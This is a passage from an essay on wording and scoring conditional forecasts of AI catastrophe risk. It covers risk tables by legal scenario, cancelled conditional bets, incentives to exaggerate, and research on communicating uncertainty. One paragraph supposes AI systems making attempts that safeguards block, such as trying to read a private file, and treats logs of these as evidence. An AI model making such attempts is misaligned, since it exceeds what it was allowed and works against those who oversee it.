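| A US law lets officials block unsafe models or limit computing power | 35% | 8% | 2.8% |
| Enacted laws and present company policies, with nothing more | 35% | 12% | 4.2% |
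| Congress has overridden state AI laws, or companies have weakened their policies | 15% | 16% | 2.4% |
| All together | 100% | | 10.0% |

Some cases fit more than one row. The Senate draft, for example, fits both the second row and the last. A judge therefore starts at the top of the table and uses the first row that applies, which puts the Senate draft in the second row. Smaller improvements, such as a Compact without binding duties, stay in the third row, which keeps the table short but makes it less precise.

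The warning separates the date for judging the response from the period for counting the harm. If both covered the same two years, a disaster early in the period could prompt Congress to pass a strict law. The disaster would then be counted in the strict-law row, and strict laws would look dangerous because they follow disasters. Because of this separation, the warning leaves out 2027. A warning about that year would need its own figure, based mostly on measures that already exist.

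A reader who mistakes one of the two figures in the text for the other overstates the danger by only a fifth. The table matters more to a legislator, because the risk in its worst row is four times the risk in its best. But the difference between 12% and 8% probably understates how much the second row's law would reduce the risk, because governments are more likely to pass such a law when models look dangerous. If the warning is meant to support a particular bill, its author should also estimate how much passing the bill would change the risk if circumstances were otherwise identical.

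### Judging whether the condition was met

The economist Robin Hanson proposed markets in which people bet on what will happen if a government adopts a policy. If the government doesn't adopt it, the market cancels and refunds the bets. Conditional forecasting questions usually follow the same rule, and it suits warnings too. If Congress passes a law that brings about the conditions in the second row, the 12% figure is void. It counts as neither right nor wrong, so its author should not claim credit for it, whatever happens next.

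Two other parts of the warning can still be scored. The chances assigned to the four rows can be scored at the end of 2027, when one of the four will have happened. The overall 10% can be scored at the end of 2029 whichever row happened, because it allowed for all four. A third option would be to remove the effect of later laws, as CBO does, if there were agreed estimates of what each AI law did.

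The conditions in a warning need more careful wording than they usually get. Suppose a warning had begun "if Anthropic meets its threshold for AI-accelerated research". On 10 November 2026, the company said in a securities filing that it had met the threshold, based on "what we expect from future models". A day earlier, it had said in its document on the model Claude Mythos 5.2 that it did not consider that model to have met the threshold. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, notes that both statements can be true, since one concerns the company's overall direction and the other a single model. Anyone judging whether the warning's condition had been met would need to know in advance which statement counted.

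Sources can disagree even about when a law was adopted. The European Parliament's briefing says that Parliament and the Council adopted the Digital Omnibus on 29 May, while Raposo puts Parliament's adoption in June. A condition with a deadline of 31 May would be met according to one source but not the other, so the author should name the source that settles it. The author should also say whether a law counts if it has passed but a court has suspended it. For the model warning, the sensible rule is to count a law only if officials can use it on 31 December 2027.

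Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026) points out that incident reports under the RAISE Act are exempt from the state's public records law. People would hear about 50 deaths but might not hear that an AI model had helped to cause them, so the warning should name someone with access to the reports or allow a published official finding as evidence.

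The outcome of one warning is weak evidence about its author's judgement, since an event with a 12% chance usually doesn't happen. Twenty similar, independent warnings would provide stronger evidence. If each gave a 12% chance of harm and every warning's condition was met, the chance of seeing no harm would be about 8%, so the absence of harm would be some evidence that the warnings were exaggerated. But if each condition has only a 35% chance of being met, it would take about 57 warnings to get 20 that can be scored.

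Cancelling also creates an incentive to exaggerate. An author who is sure that Congress will act can publish a frightening figure for inaction, knowing that it will never be checked. Yiling Chen and colleagues showed in *Decision Markets with Good Incentives* (2011) that forecasters do best by being honest if the decision-maker gives every option some chance of being chosen at random and gives more weight to forecasts about the less likely options. A forecast about an option with a one-in-ten chance counts ten times as much when that option is chosen. This could work for a company testing two versions of a product, but no parliament will choose its AI laws at random. The best substitute is probably to ask several forecasters with no stake in the decision for the same conditional figures and publish them beside the author's own.

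### "People acted, so I was right"

Suppose governments do act, 2029 ends without a disaster, and the author claims that the warning was correct. This could mean both that the danger was real and the action prevented it, and that the warning caused the action. The second claim would need evidence from the people who acted. Neither claim establishes the other, since governments can ignore a true warning or change the law in response to a false one.

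The absence of a disaster is almost no evidence for the first part. Suppose the author put the risk at 12% without action and 4% with it, while a sceptic put it at 1% either way. Once action was taken, the author saw a 96% chance of no disaster and the sceptic saw a 99% chance, so the absence of a disaster fits the sceptic's view very slightly better.

The reverse argument, that the warning was wrong because nothing happened, is not much stronger. If governments had done nothing, the author would have put the chance of no disaster at 88%, and the sceptic would have put it at 99%. The absence of a disaster would then favour the sceptic by only about 1.1 to 1.

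Better evidence comes from traces that the danger leaves even when the harm does not occur. An engineer who says that repairs saved a bridge has a good case if the steel that workers removed was cracked almost through, whatever has happened to the bridge since. The AI equivalent might be logs of attempts that a safeguard blocked. Suppose the author expected a 60% chance of finding a serious blocked attempt and the sceptic expected 5%. Finding one would favour the author by twelve to one, which is much stronger evidence than the quiet years provide against the warning. Investigators would still have to show that the attempt could have caused the harm described, and a blocked attempt to read a private file would not be enough to show a near-catastrophe.

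Gaps in protection can also help investigators estimate a safeguard's effect. If they can find out what got through during the eleven-month gap in Anthropic's classifier, they can estimate what it normally stops. They can also compare developers that adopt a safeguard at different times, provided that their models are similarly capable. Comparing states is less promising than comparing forests was, because a company usually offers the same model across the country, and New York's law may change how the company behaves in Texas.

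An author can make this easier by saying in the original warning what traces to look for. Otherwise, anyone who searches hard enough afterwards will find some incident that looks like a narrowly avoided catastrophe.

### Whether several numbers blunt a warning

Campaigners may object that a table of estimates won't move people to act. A single alarming figure is easy to remember, and a reader who sees 10%, 12% or 4%, depending on the baseline, may conclude that the experts don't know.

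Research on risk communication gives some reason to doubt that numbers put people off. In *Uncertainty forecasts improve weather-related decisions and attenuate the effects of forecast error* (2012), Susan Joslyn and Jared LeClerc asked people to act as the manager of a road maintenance company and decide each night whether to pay to salt the roads. People given uncertainty estimates with the temperature forecast made better decisions and trusted the forecast more than people given the forecast alone. They were also less reluctant to act after forecasts had been wrong. Advice on whether to salt did not improve decisions by itself, but combining it with uncertainty estimates produced the best results.

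Anne Marthe van der Bles and colleagues tested trust more directly in *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (2020). In five experiments with 5,780 people, one of them on the BBC News website, admitting uncertainty reduced trust only slightly. Most of the drop came from vague verbal statements rather than numerical ranges.

Neither study quite answers the objection, because both concern uncertainty about a single quantity, while readers of a conditional warning must keep track of two different futures. The road managers also had many nights to learn from their mistakes, which nobody will have with an AI catastrophe. Still, the studies make it unlikely that people stop listening when a warning contains more than one number. Journalists covering Paul Christiano's lectures kept the most frightening number and dropped its condition, which suggests that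 such omissions are the bigger problem.

Conditional figures may also motivate people. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei rejects the idea that building AI is like rolling dice with "some fixed, random probability of disaster", and argues that the size of the risk depends on what developers and governments choose to do. He runs a company that builds AI, so he has an interest in saying that good choices can make it safe. But a 10% risk stated alone does sound like a roll of the dice, whereas people who are told that the risk falls from 12% to 8% if a law passes can ask for that law.

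The wording should make the condition hard to remove. An editor can easily drop the last five words of "There is a 12% risk of disaster if governments do nothing more", whereas "Governments can cut the risk of an AI disaster from 12% to 8%" makes no sense with half of it removed. The headline figure should be the forecast, because it does the least harm when quoted alone, and the full table can go on a second page. An author who is still unsure could show the draft to a few dozen people outside the field and ask what they now expect to happen. If most of them answer with the no-action figure, the warning needs rewriting.
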